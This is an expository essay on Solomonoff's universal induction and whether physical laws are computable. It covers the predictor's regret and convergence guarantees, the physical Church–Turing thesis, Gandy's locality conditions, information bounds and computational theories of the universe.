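# Whether the physical world is computable, and what that means for universal induction

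## Universal induction and what it assumes about the world

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction. The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published it in 1964, and Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, gave it a rigorous form around 1970. The theory describes an ideal predictor that receives a stream of observations one at a time, considers every program that could be producing the stream, and gives more weight to shorter programs. No computer can run this predictor exactly, but it serves as a standard for judging practical methods. Two of the theory's advocates, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), go further in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, where they hold that Solomonoff's work arguably solves the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference.

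According to the best-known theorem about the predictor, its predictions converge on the correct probabilities if some program could, in principle, calculate those probabilities. It is not obvious that the physical world meets this condition. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction* that anyone who calls the theorem truly universal is committed to a claim about physics, roughly that nature is computable, which he finds hard to evaluate. He also cites a 1985 quip by the statistician Schervish that nature, as far as he knew, does not work under the computability limits that bind statisticians.

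### Predicting a stream of bits

The theory takes observations encoded as 0s and 1s. This loses little generality, since instrument readings, text and images can all be encoded this way, and Rathmanner and Hutter explain how to recast classification and regression as sequence prediction.

A predictor gives a probability for the next bit after each finite history x. Multiplying these probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string, so a predictor is equivalent to a probability law over sequences. A law μ assigns to each finite string x the probability μ(x) that the sequence begins with x. It must satisfy μ(empty string) = 1 and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), where x0 and x1 are x followed by 0 and by 1. The probability that the next bit after x is 1 is μ(x1)/μ(x). For a fair coin, μ(x) = 2^−n for every string x of n bits. For a deterministic process, μ is 1 on every prefix of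 the sequence it produces and 0 on all other strings.

"Computable" here means computable by a Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of a computer, which follows a finite table of instructions to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. Turing proved that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine correctly for every program whether it ever stops. If a program does stop, running it long enough will show that it does, but no amount of waiting can establish that a program will run forever.

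### Computable, computable from below, computable in the limit

A law μ is a computable measure if a single algorithm can compute the probability μ assigns to any finite string, to any desired precision. A coin that lands heads with probability 1/3 has a computable law, but a coin whose bias encodes the answers to the halting problem in its binary digits does not.

A quantity is lower-semicomputable if an algorithm can produce rising estimates that converge to it, even if there is no way to tell how close they are. Some numbers that no algorithm can compute are lower-semicomputable. The standard example is Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a random program halts on a fixed universal machine. An algorithm can run all programs in parallel and, each time one halts, add 2^−(its length) to a running total. The total rises towards Ω and never exceeds it, but we can't tell how far it still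 has to rise, because that depends on which of the programs still running will halt.

Limit-computability is a weaker condition. It requires only that the algorithm's approximations eventually converge to the value, and they may rise and fall along the way. A typical example is the ratio of two quantities that are each approximated from below, since the estimated ratio rises when the numerator's estimate increases and falls when the denominator's does. Hutter (2003), in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors*, explains that in finite time a user can obtain an interval around a computable value and a lower bound on a lower-semicomputable one, but no bound on a value that is only limit-computable.

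These distinctions matter because no algorithm can list exactly the computable measures, which is an obstacle to building the predictor by mixing them all together. Kusum (2026) notes this in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* when explaining why Solomonoff's approach uses a larger class. Each computable measure has a finite program, so there are only countably many, and each can be given a positive weight while the total stays at or below 1. But listing them would require separating the programs that produce output forever from those that eventually stop producing it, which is a form of the halting problem.

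The solution is to include programs that may stop producing output. Such a program defines a semimeasure, a law ν with ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x), where the missing probability is the probability that output stops after x. An algorithm can list all lower-semicomputable semimeasures by listing all programs of the right type, without determining which of them keep producing output. These semimeasures form the hypothesis class of universal induction, the set of laws to which the predictor gives positive prior weight.

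This larger class mostly does not make the condition on the world less strict, and Hutter gives the reason in passing. Suppose a lower-semicomputable law loses no probability. The probabilities of all strings of a given length then sum to 1, so subtracting the lower bounds for all the other strings from 1 gives an upper bound for the remaining one. As the lower bounds rise, the upper bound falls to meet the string's true probability, so the law is computable. Every law that the larger class adds must therefore lose some probability. For a world that never stops supplying observations, the class still contains only the computable measures.

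### The universal predictor M

M has two definitions, and it helps to have both. One starts from a universal machine, a machine that can imitate every other machine once it has the right instructions. It belongs to a type that Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, describes in detail, the monotone Turing machine: it reads its input tape in one direction and writes its output tape in one direction, so that it can never take back a bit. Let fair coin flips supply the input. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. A particular program of length l turns up on the input tape with probability 2^−l, so

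M(x) = the sum of 2^−(length of p), over the minimal programs p that make the output begin with x.

"Minimal" means that no shorter prefix of p already produces the string. A 20-bit program adds about one millionth to M. A string of a million zeros has a short program and so a fairly large M, whereas most million-bit strings have no program much shorter than themselves.

The other definition is a Bayesian mixture:

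M(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x), with weights w(ν) = 2^−K(ν),

where ν runs over all lower-semicomputable semimeasures and K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Short programs get large weights, which is how the theory expresses a preference for simple hypotheses.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) explains why random typing gives the same thing as a careful weighting of hypotheses. A random input begins with the code for any given machine with probability 2^−(length of that code), and the random bits that follow act as that machine's coin flips. Random programs are thus already a weighted mixture of machines. For fixed choices of machine and weights, the two formulas agree up to a constant factor. Sterkenburg reports the stronger result that, as the universal machine and the weights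 vary, the two recipes produce exactly the same family of predictors.

M(x) is lower-semicomputable, since one can run all programs in parallel and add up their contributions as they appear. The predictions are ratios, M(x1)/M(x), which are only limit-computable. No computable predictor has the same guarantees as M.

Those guarantees all come from one property, dominance. Every term in the mixture is zero or positive, so the whole sum is at least as large as any single term:

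M(x) = Σ w(ν)·ν(x) ≥ w(μ)·μ(x), for every μ in the class and every string x.

For each law in the class, M assigns the data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the law assigns, and this fraction does not shrink as the data grow.

### A guarantee for every sequence

If a predictor gave probability p to the outcome that occurs, its log loss is −log₂ p bits. The loss is zero if p was 1, one bit if p was 1/2, and three bits if p was 1/8. Because the probabilities multiply along a string x, the losses add, and the total loss of a predictor ν on x is −log₂ ν(x).

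The regret of M against a rival μ is M's total loss minus the rival's. Dominance bounds it at once:

regret = log₂( μ(x) / M(x) ) ≤ −log₂ w(μ) = K(μ).

If the rival has a 100-bit program, M's loss exceeds the rival's by at most 100 bits on every sequence, whatever its length or source. If the rival's loss over a million observations is 400,000 bits, M's is at most 400,100. This regret guarantee assumes nothing about the world, and it would hold even if an adversary picked the bits. But it only bounds M's loss relative to that of other predictors, so if every predictor in the mixture does badly on some stream, M may do badly too.

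It also depends on log loss. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that if a predictor must guess 0 or 1 and is scored by its number of mistakes, an adversarial sequence can make M wrong every time, while one of the two constant guesses is right at least half the time.

### A guarantee for computable worlds

Now suppose that a computable measure μ actually generates the data. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that M's predictions then approach the true probabilities, and that the total error is finite:

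expected value of Σ ( M(0|history) − μ(0|history) )² ≤ (ln 2 / 2)·K(μ) + a constant.

The sum runs over all time steps from the first to infinity, and the expectation averages over the sequences that μ might produce. Because the total is finite, the errors shrink to zero with probability 1.

For a 100-bit law the right-hand side is about 35, plus the constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, state the same bound as k·ln √2 for a k-bit law. Each occasion on which M's probability is off by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such occasions over the infinite future is below about 3,500, ignoring the constant. Rathmanner and Hutter quote a figure twice as large, K(μ)·ln 2 or about 69, because they add up the errors on both symbols instead of one.

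In a deterministic world, the bound needs no squaring or averaging. If a 100-bit program computes the sequence itself, the probabilities that M gives to the wrong continuation sum to at most about 69 plus a constant. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* derives this from the inequality 1 − p ≤ −ln p. The error at each step is therefore no larger than the log loss at that step, and dominance already limits the total log loss.

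The same idea shows in general how the bound on regret implies the bound on squared error. The regret, averaged over the sequences that μ generates, is at most 100 bits, or about 69 in natural-log units, and it is the sum of one term per time step. By a standard inequality, each term is at least twice the expected squared error at that step, so the total expected squared error is at most half of 69, or about 35.

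Ebtekar and colleagues compare the two guarantees, whose mathematics is nearly the same but whose claims are very different. The regret guarantee holds for any data, but it compares M only with predictors in the mixture, and the bound depends on the predictor. The convergence guarantee holds only for data generated by a computable law μ, but it compares M with every predictor, including uncomputable ones, because on average no predictor does better than μ on data that μ generates. Which guarantee matters is disputed. Only the convergence guarantee needs realizability, the assumption that the true law of the environment belongs to the predictor's hypothesis class.

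Both bounds depend on the choice of universal machine, and Young notes that a poor choice can make them arbitrarily large. This is a weakness when one wants a numerical bound for a particular short data set. But switching machines changes M's total loss by at most a constant, however long the stream, so it does not affect how the loss grows.

The regret guarantee covers some streams that the convergence guarantee does not. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a stream repeats the bit before it, but no computable law governs the odd-numbered bits. The stream as a whole then has no computable law, so the convergence guarantee doesn't apply. The regret guarantee still does. A simple predictor that is certain of the repeats and assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 on the other bits loses n/2 bits over n observations, and M loses at most a constant more. But this bounds only M's total loss. In principle,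 M could do better than the simple predictor on the odd bits and lose that gain by predicting the even bits badly, even though their pattern is obvious.

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane found, as Kusum recounts, that raw M can fail to learn the repetition in this case. If M is rescaled so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 sum to one, it learns the repetition and every other computable pattern of this partial kind. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that the squared errors on the patterned bits have a finite sum, but their bound grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, while Solomonoff's grows only in proportion to it. They do not know whether the exponential bound can be improved. For some computable patterns, the unsquared errors have an infinite sum. Universal induction can therefore still learn the lawful part of a partly lawful world, but with much weaker guarantees about how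 soon.

### Five things "the world is uncomputable" can mean

The sentence "the world is uncomputable" has at least five readings, and they differ in what they do to M.

1. The law of the observations is uncomputable: no algorithm can calculate the probability of the next observation from the past ones. The coin whose bias encodes the halting problem is a case.
2. The state of the world is uncomputable. The positions and velocities of particles at some moment might be real numbers whose digits no program generates, even if the rule that carries one state to the next is an ordinary computable equation.
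3. A constant of nature is uncomputable. One fixed number, such as the strength of the electromagnetic force, might have digits that no program produces. Unlike a state, which can differ from place to place and from moment to moment, a constant is the same number in every experiment.
4. The sequence of outcomes is uncomputable. A fair coin tossed forever produces an uncomputable sequence with probability 1, because the computable sequences are countable and each has probability zero. The law of the coin, 2^−n for each string of n tosses, could hardly be easier to compute.
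5. Some fact about the infinite long run is uncomputable. Imagine a universe that consists of one computer running one program. Anyone can calculate its condition after any given number of steps, yet there may be no general method for finding out whether it will ever reach a certain condition.

Only an uncomputable law directly contradicts the assumption behind the convergence guarantee. An uncomputable state or constant may contradict it indirectly by making the law of the observations uncomputable, which depends on how many of its digits ever influence what an observer sees. The guarantee can hold in full even when the sequence of outcomes is uncomputable. For a fair coin, for example, M's probabilities converge to the correct value of 1/2. An unanswerable question about the infinite future need not affect the prediction of the next observation.

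Being hard to predict is different from being uncomputable. Weather is hard to forecast because small errors in the measured state grow quickly and because the calculations are heavy. The heavy calculations don't matter for M, because its definition ignores running time. A program that needs a billion years to print its next bit gets the same weight as a fast one of the same length.

### A yardstick: how fast the excess loss grows

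Even if we know an assumption fails, we still need to measure how much the failure worsens M's predictions. One way is to take M's total log loss on the first n observations, −log₂ M(x₁…xₙ), subtract the best achievable total loss on the same observations, and see how the difference grows with n.

The difference is bounded. Ebtekar and colleagues show that M's total loss on n bits is at most n plus a constant. This is because one of the machines in the mixture copies its input to its output, so every string has a program only slightly longer than itself. In any world, M's total loss therefore exceeds that of always predicting each bit with probability one half by at most a fixed number of bits.

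Below that ceiling, the excess may stay bounded, as it does on average when a computable measure generates the data. It may also grow more slowly than n. If it grew like log₂ n, it would be about 20 bits after a million observations, or 0.00002 bits per observation, which would hardly matter in practice. Growth in proportion to n is the serious case, because the average excess per observation then stays the same no matter how much data M is given.

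The meaning of "best achievable" depends on whether the data have a true law. If they do, that law is the natural comparison, since no predictor has a lower expected loss. For a single sequence without a stated law, it depends on which predictors are being compared. Fair coin tosses and the binary digits of Ω illustrate the difference. M's loss on the first n bits is n, give or take a constant, in both cases (for the coin tosses, with probability 1). The coin's own law also has a loss of n bits, so M does at most a constant worse on the tosses. On the digits of Ω, a predictor with access to an oracle, an external source of answers to halting questions, would have no loss, so M's excess loss would be about n bits. Yet no computable predictor beats M on those digits by more than a constant, because the regret guarantee holds for every sequence. Uncomputability in the world can therefore make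 M's excess loss keep growing only relative to a predictor outside the mixture.

M can predict nearly as well as the true law even when that law is uncomputable. Suppose a coin with an uncomputable bias is tossed once, at the beginning of time, and the world then produces zeros forever or ones forever, depending on the result. The law of the observations is uncomputable because the probability of the first bit is. But both possible streams have very short programs, so after a few dozen bits M predicts the rest with near certainty. Its total excess loss relative to the law stays below a small constant. A law therefore need not belong to the hypothesis class to be learnable, though belonging is enough.

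## The claim that every physical process can be simulated by a computer

M's convergence guarantee holds in any world whose observations follow a computable law. Those who think our world qualifies often appeal to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, the claim that a universal computing machine can simulate every finite physical system. Only some versions of the principle would put the law of our observations in M's hypothesis class.

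### From human calculators to physical systems

The original Church–Turing thesis, which Alonzo Church and Alan Turing put forward independently in 1936, holds that a Turing machine can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with pencil and paper. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, retraces Turing's argument that a person can use only finitely many symbols, because in an infinite stock some would be too alike to tell apart. For a similar reason, a person has only finitely many relevant states of mind, and can take in only a limited number of symbols at a glance. These claims are about people, so they leave open what a magnet or a star might do. Svozil, in *Physics and metaphysics looks at computation*, finds that the thesis appears to hold for pencil-and-paper work but considers it an open question whether physics has the same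 limits.

The physicist David Deutsch replaced the human calculator with an arbitrary physical system. Deutsch (1985) claimed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal machine operating "by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". A simulation is perfect if no experiment could distinguish the machine's outputs from the system's, which requires both sets of outputs to have the same probabilities. A machine operates by finite means if at each step only a finite part of it moves, that motion depends only on a finite part, and a finite rule describes the motion.

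A Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a classical system, because the system has a continuum of possible states and the machine has only countably many finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and argued that it can perfectly simulate any real system with a finite-dimensional state space, where the dimension is the largest number of outcomes that a single measurement can distinguish. Because real systems always exchange some noise with their surroundings, Deutsch showed that every physically possible evolution of such a system is a weighted average of finitely many evolutions that the quantum computer can carry out. The computer chooses among them at random, using those weights as probabilities.

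Deutsch's quantum computer gets its weights from qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A qubit prepared at an angle θ gives 0 with probability cos²θ, and θ can be any real number. As Deutsch points out, the computer can therefore reproduce even uncomputable probabilities, while a Turing machine with a supply of random bits can only come arbitrarily close to them. The quantum computer computes exactly the same functions from integers to integers as a Turing machine, though it may compute some of them faster. But because it can also reproduce uncomputable probabilities, Deutsch's principle could be true of a world whose law lies outside M's hypothesis class.

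In the same year, Wolfram (1985) wrote in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* that one expects ordinary universal computers to be able to simulate any physical system, provided that information has a finite density and travels at a finite rate, and that space has finitely many dimensions. He was mainly interested in systems whose behaviour nobody can predict faster than by following each step. M's definition ignores running time, so these systems don't undermine its guarantee.

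### Three strengths of the physical thesis

The most ambitious thesis is that every aspect of every physical system is computable, including its infinite future. If it were true, the law of our observations would also be computable. But Wolfram's examples of cellular automata count against it. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that repeatedly update their states by a fixed rule that depends on their neighbours. Some automata can simulate any computer, and for these no algorithm can determine in every case whether a starting pattern will eventually die out. The thesis would therefore be false in a universe with unlimited room for such an automaton. M would still work there, because it only requires that each step can be calculated.

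A more moderate thesis holds that a Turing machine can simulate every system to any desired accuracy. On one reading, each system has a single program that simulates it and takes the desired accuracy as an input. If that program also includes the starting state and a way of reading off the observer's data, it computes the law of the observations, and M's convergence guarantee applies.

The claim may instead mean only that, for each level of accuracy, some program simulates the process to that accuracy. This is true even of a coin whose bias has uncomputable digits, since one program can contain the first three digits and another the first thirty. The coin's law is outside M's hypothesis class, but M still predicts the coin well. Suppose that for every ε > 0 there is a program whose expected loss is within ε bits per observation of the true law's. By the regret guarantee, M's expected excess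 loss after n observations is at most εn plus the length of that program. Because this holds for every ε, the average excess per observation falls towards zero.

The weakest thesis is that any function a physical device can compute is computable by a Turing machine. This thesis needs a definition of what a device computes. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, show that one system can count as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how its states map to inputs and outputs. The uncomputability could come entirely from an uncomputable map rather than from the device, so Deutsch requires that the labels have a finite specification. Szudzik (2012), in *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?*, adds that the device must be reliable. A detector that displays 0 or 1 at random may happen to match an uncomputable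 function, but it does not compute that function, because it could have displayed something else.

This thesis could be true in a world with an uncomputable law. Deutsch argues that if a system's dynamics depended on an uncomputable function, someone could in principle use the system to compute it. That seems right for repeatable experiments. But suppose a physical process tosses an endless series of coins, each only once. Coin n lands heads with probability 2/3 if the nth binary digit of Ω is 1, and with probability 1/3 if it is 0. One toss is weak evidence about the digit and can't be repeated, so nobody can reliably compute Ω this way. Predicting with the true law gives an average loss of about 0.92 bits per toss. M's average loss is one bit, because adding independent noise to an incompressible sequence leaves it incompressible, so M's total excess loss grows by about 0.08 bits per toss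 forever.

### Gandy's argument from locality and finiteness

In 1980, the logician Robin Gandy tried to derive computability from more basic physical assumptions. Arrighi and Dowek (2011), in *The physical Church-Turing thesis and the principles of quantum theory*, restate his argument with five conditions. They show that each condition is necessary by describing, for each one, an uncomputable world that meets the other four. In the table, U is a set of whole numbers for which no algorithm can decide membership, such as the set of numbers that encode halting programs.

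| Condition | An uncomputable world that violates only this condition |
|---|---|
| Space is homogeneous: every place has the same possible states and the same rule | The rule flips the bit in cell i exactly when i is in U |
| Time is homogeneous: the rule never changes | At step i, the rule flips every bit exactly when i is in U |
| Information has bounded density: a finite region has finitely many possible states | Each cell holds a whole number of any size, and the rule applies an uncomputable function to it |
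| Information has bounded velocity: a region's next state depends only on its near surroundings | A bit next to a row of i ones flips exactly when i is in U, however long the row |
| Quiescence: all but a finite region starts out blank, and this remains true | The rule changes nothing, but the starting pattern spells out U |

The proof that the five conditions together imply computability starts by dividing space into unit cubes. Every cube has the same finite list of possible states. Its next state depends only on its current state and those of the 26 cubes that touch it, and the same rule applies everywhere and at all times. A finite table can therefore hold all the physical laws of this world. The starting state is a finite pattern on a blank background, so a computer can store it and apply the table as many times as needed.

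If each cube had two possible states, the table would have 2^27 rows, or about 134 million, with one bit in each. M's guarantee requires only that such a table exists, even if nobody ever discovers it.

### The quantum version

Gandy's density condition conflicts with quantum theory, in which even a single qubit has a continuum of states. Arrighi and Dowek instead require any measurement of a finite region to have finitely many possible outcomes, which makes the region's state space finite-dimensional. They also require evolution to be unitary, meaning that it is reversible and preserves total probability.

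Bounded velocity is harder to adapt because two regions can be entangled, and then the state of each region separately does not determine their joint state. For ordinary probabilities, a rule about how each region changes is too weak to fix how the whole changes (Arrighi and Dowek, 2023, *The principle of a finite density of information*). But a unitary evolution with bounded velocity always breaks down into local operations on neighbouring cells. Each operation is a finite matrix, and a computer can multiply matrices if it can compute their entries.

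The claim needs some such restriction. Michael Nielsen observed that quantum theory, taken literally, allows any unitary evolution. One such evolution takes a program's number and a bit, and flips the bit if and only if the program halts, which no computer can do for every program. Gandy-style conditions exclude it, since a bounded region can't hold every program number and a local rule can't read an arbitrarily long one in a single step.

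The quantum theorem makes two questionable assumptions. The first is that state spaces are finite-dimensional. This is a substantive claim about nature, since in standard quantum theory even one particle moving along a line has an infinite-dimensional state space. The second is that the amplitudes, the complex numbers that determine the probabilities of outcomes, come from a restricted set of computable numbers. Arrighi and Dowek argue that this restriction matters little if space and time are discrete. But it comes close to assuming that the constants of nature are computable, which is part of what one would like to prove.

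Deriving the principle from limits on the density and velocity of information has an advantage over adopting it directly, because an experiment could refute those limits once physicists specify them. No experiment could directly refute the claim that some program simulates a given system, because there are infinitely many programs to rule out. Deutsch acknowledges this and compares his principle to the conservation of energy, which physicists also test only through more specific theories.

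### How much information fits in a region

In Newtonian physics a finite region can contain infinitely much information. Arrighi and Dowek give the example of a caliper, whose jaws could stand at a distance with digits that record an infinite sequence. Later physics gives reasons to think this is impossible. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed an upper bound on the information in a sphere of radius R that contains total energy E:

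I ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2) bits,

where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. For one kilogram, E = mc² is about 9 × 10^16 joules. With a radius of one metre, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^43 bits. Deutsch cites a related bound from black-hole thermodynamics that depends only on the area of the enclosing surface. For the same sphere it allows about 1.7 × 10^70 bits, whatever the sphere contains.

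If such bounds are correct, they support Gandy's density condition. But finite information does not by itself make a law computable, because the bounds limit how many states an observer can distinguish in a region, not which numbers can appear in the law that governs those states. One toss of a coin yields at most one bit, even if the coin's bias encodes the halting problem. Similarly, a quantum system with finitely many distinguishable states can be in a state with an uncomputable amplitude. Arrighi and Dowek credit Nielsen with observing that if a process keeps producing systems in such a state, repeated measurements will reveal more and more digits of the amplitude.

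Even where finiteness guarantees a computable law, the resulting bound on M's errors may be useless in practice. A program for the kilogram might have to include its starting state, which could take up to 2.6 × 10^43 bits. The regret guarantee would then allow M an excess loss of that size, far more than the number of observations anyone will make.

### Objections

In *Quantum Information Theory and The Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (2004), the philosopher Christopher Timpson argues against Deutsch that no physical principle underlies the original Church–Turing thesis. The difference in subject matter between the original thesis and the physical one supports him, because if someone found a natural process with uncomputable behaviour, people with pencil and paper could still calculate only what Turing machines can. Bédard sides with Deutsch, arguing that a mathematician is a physical system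 and that Turing was describing one. The dispute matters little for M, because every physical process could be computable even if Timpson is right about where the original thesis gets its support.

A more technical doubt comes from particle physics. To simulate quantum fields, physicists usually replace continuous space and time with a lattice of points. The weak nuclear force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and theories with this feature, called chiral gauge theories, are hard to put on a lattice. Straightforward attempts produce unwanted mirror particles that cancel the difference. Several proposals aim to avoid this, but as of 2025 none had won general acceptance as a full lattice version of the Standard Model, the established theory of elementary particles. Physicists do calculate weak-force processes very accurately by other approximations, but nobody has shown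 that these can be made as accurate as desired. The principle has therefore not been demonstrated for a central part of known physics, though this is much weaker evidence against it than a proof that no algorithm exists.

Quantum gravity might involve an uncomputable law. In one approach, physicists calculate a probability by summing over all possible four-dimensional spacetimes, counting equivalent shapes once. But no algorithm can decide in general whether two finitely described four-dimensional shapes are equivalent, as Wolfram mentions. Robert Geroch and James Hartle warned in 1986 that the predictions of such a theory might therefore be uncomputable numbers. If they were, the convergence guarantee would no longer be justified. However, the undecidability rules out only the obvious way of doing the sum, which is to list each shape once. Another method might give the same answer, or the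 correct theory might use a different sum. Deutsch left open whether nature obeys his principle until physicists better understand the states and dynamics of the universe, and there is still no complete theory of quantum gravity to test the principle against.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the principle as a conjecture that modern physics does not support. They are responding to the argument that computers could in principle match human intelligence because they could simulate a brain. They argue that physics provides very incomplete models that mostly suit artificial or idealized settings. Simulating a brain would require the equations and the initial quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and their environment, which they say nobody can obtain. They are right that the principle is unproven. But they explicitly do not claim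 that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known, and M's guarantee doesn't require anyone to know the dynamics in advance.

They also object that complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that averages over one history can differ from averages over all possible histories. This is a problem for methods that assume future data will resemble a fixed sample, but M's guarantee doesn't assume this and covers any computable law, however much it changes over time. Their argument has more force against the size of the bound, because a law that requires the details of 10^26 particles may need a program far too long for M to learn from any realistic amount of data.

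## A universe that is itself a program

According to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, a computer could simulate physical systems. Some physicists and computer scientists have gone further and proposed that the universe is itself a computation. If the universe's program is finite, and another finite program picks out what an observer sees, the observations follow a computable law and M's convergence guarantee applies. In some of these proposals, all programs run. If ours is a random one among them, M's weights are the actual chances of being in each world.

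### Worlds that compute their next state

Konrad Zuse, a German engineer who completed a programmable computer in 1941, proposed in the 1960s that the universe runs on a cellular automaton, and set out the idea in *Rechnender Raum* (*Calculating Space*, 1969). Particles would be patterns that travel across the grid of cells. The American computer scientist Edward Fredkin later hypothesized that every physical quantity, including space and time, is discrete and finite. He favoured reversible automata, in which each state has exactly one predecessor, so no information disappears.

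In the project Wolfram launched in 2020, the world is a network of relations among abstract points rather than a grid. A rule repeatedly replaces small patterns in the network with other patterns. For example, one rule takes two relations that share a point, adds a new point, and replaces the two relations with four. Space would be the large-scale shape of the network. None of the three has produced a specific rule that reproduces known particle physics.

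Experiments on entangled particles restrict such models. Suppose two distant detectors each have two settings and always display +1 or −1. In a deterministic automaton whose cells affect only their neighbours, a detector's result can depend on its own setting and on what the particle brings from the source, but not on the other detector's setting a moment earlier. Let a and a′ be the results that the first detector would give at its two settings, and b and b′ those of the second. Then

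ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′) = ±2,

because one bracket is 0 and the other is ±2. If the settings are independent of what the particles carry, the average over many pairs cannot exceed 2. Quantum theory predicts averages up to 2√2, about 2.83, and experimenters have measured values above 2. This is a form of the theorem that the physicist John Bell proved in 1964.

A deterministic model therefore needs either influences that skip over neighbouring cells or measurement settings that are correlated with the particles. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft, who builds quantum models from automata, accepts the correlation because experimenters and particles share a common past. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber adopts Zuse's thesis, and Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, denies in a single sentence that Bell's inequality is evidence against it. He is right about programs in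 general. An ordinary computer that holds both settings in memory can calculate the joint quantum probabilities, pick results with a pseudo-random generator, and exceed the limit of 2. M's hypothesis class includes such nonlocal programs, so Bell's theorem doesn't affect M's guarantee.

Relativity poses a separate problem for models built on a fixed grid. Lorentz symmetry requires the laws of physics to be the same in every direction and for every observer in uniform motion, but a fixed grid has preferred directions and a preferred state of rest. In many discrete models, very high-energy light would travel at a slightly different speed. In 2009 the Fermi space telescope recorded a gamma-ray burst from about seven billion light-years away, and a very high-energy photon arrived within a second of the burst's start. This rules out the simplest kind of speed difference, even for cells as small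 as the Planck length, about 10^−35 metres.

Defenders of automata reply that symmetry can emerge at large scales, as it does when a simulated fluid on a hexagonal grid flows equally well in all directions. Wolfram instead uses rules that produce the same network of causes and effects whatever the order of the updates, so observers in relative motion can disagree about the order but agree on the laws. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2002 that such a deterministic model cannot violate Bell's bound. If order makes no difference, one could compute each detector's result before the other detector's setting exists, so the correlations could not exceed the limit of 2. In later models, Wolfram tries to avoid this conflict by following many branches of history instead of one definite outcome. Another option is to scatter the points of spacetime at random, which leaves no preferred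 direction or state of rest. This gives up determinism, but M requires only that the probabilities be computable.

### Every program at once

Schmidhuber (1997), in *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, replaced the single world with all the computable ones. Each world must have discrete time and a finite number of bits per state. He imagines a machine that lists all programs and runs the first on every second step, the second on every second remaining step, and so on. The tenth program gets one step in 1,024, but eventually gets as many steps as it needs. Schmidhuber concludes that computing every world takes less information than computing just one, because the program that runs all the others is very short, while most individual worlds have no description much shorter than their own history.

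The physicist Max Tegmark starts from mathematical structures instead of programs. His computable universe hypothesis, in *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), holds that external reality is a mathematical structure and that each of its defining relations has an algorithm that always halts with an answer. The algorithms describe the structure and need not generate its history moment by moment. Tegmark had worried that Gödel's incompleteness theorem might undermine his broader claim that reality is mathematical, as *Some remarks on the mathematical structure of the multiverse* (2016) recounts, so he admitted only what is decidable. If an algorithm can read an observer's successive data off such a structure, the data form a computable sequence, and M's guarantee applies to them as it would to data from Zuse's automaton.

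### From random programs to the universal prior

Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, derives M by assuming that every program runs and that, before seeing any data, an observer is equally likely to be in the output of any program of at most L bits. For simplicity, he also assumes that the observer sees the whole world.

Now the observer sees a history x. Let l be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Adding bits that the program never reads does not change its output, so at least about 2^(L−l) programs of up to L bits produce x. A theorem of algorithmic information theory shows that there are not many more, because if a great many long programs produced the same string, some program shorter than l would produce it too. For x followed by a continuation y, the count is about 2^(L−l′), where l′ is the length of the shortest program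 for both together. The chance of y is the ratio of the counts:

P(y | x) ≈ 2^(L−l′) / 2^(L−l) = 2^−(l′−l).

The limit L cancels out. Suppose a 1,000-bit program produces the past and continues its pattern, while the shortest program for the past followed by a particular violation of the pattern has 1,020 bits. The violation then has a chance of about one in a million. As L grows, the exact ratios approach M's predictions.

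The derivation does not assume a preference for simple programs. It counts all programs of up to L bits equally, and most of them are nearly L bits long. Short programs are still favored because so many long ones are short ones with padding.

In other settings, M's weights are a choice that the guarantees justify afterwards, but here they are the frequencies with which the worlds occur. No predictor has a lower average log loss over those worlds than M.

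### Does computability favour short programs?

Hutter lists the computability of the world and the random choice of program as separate assumptions. Discovering that physics is computable would support M's hypothesis class but not its weights. The convergence guarantee requires only that the true law have some positive weight, so a mixture that gave a certain 1,000-bit law more weight than any 10-bit law would also converge in every computable world, though with different bounds.

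Schmidhuber disagrees, and in *The New AI* he calls Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, "just a natural by-product of a computability assumption". But the assumption he has in mind concerns the probability distribution from which our universe comes. Suppose this distribution P is computable. One can then give every history x a code of about −log₂ P(x) bits, and a program for P can decode it. So K(x) is at most about −log₂ P(x) + K(P), which means that

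P(x) ≤ about 2^(K(P) − K(x)).

A simple P must therefore give a low probability to each complex history, but it need not give simple histories a high probability. For example, the fair-coin law is computable, and it gives a million zeros the same tiny probability as any other string of a million bits.

Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* also argues against Tegmark's suggestion that all mathematical structures have equal weight, because no probability distribution can give infinitely many things the same positive probability. This is correct, but M gives only one of many possible unequal weightings.

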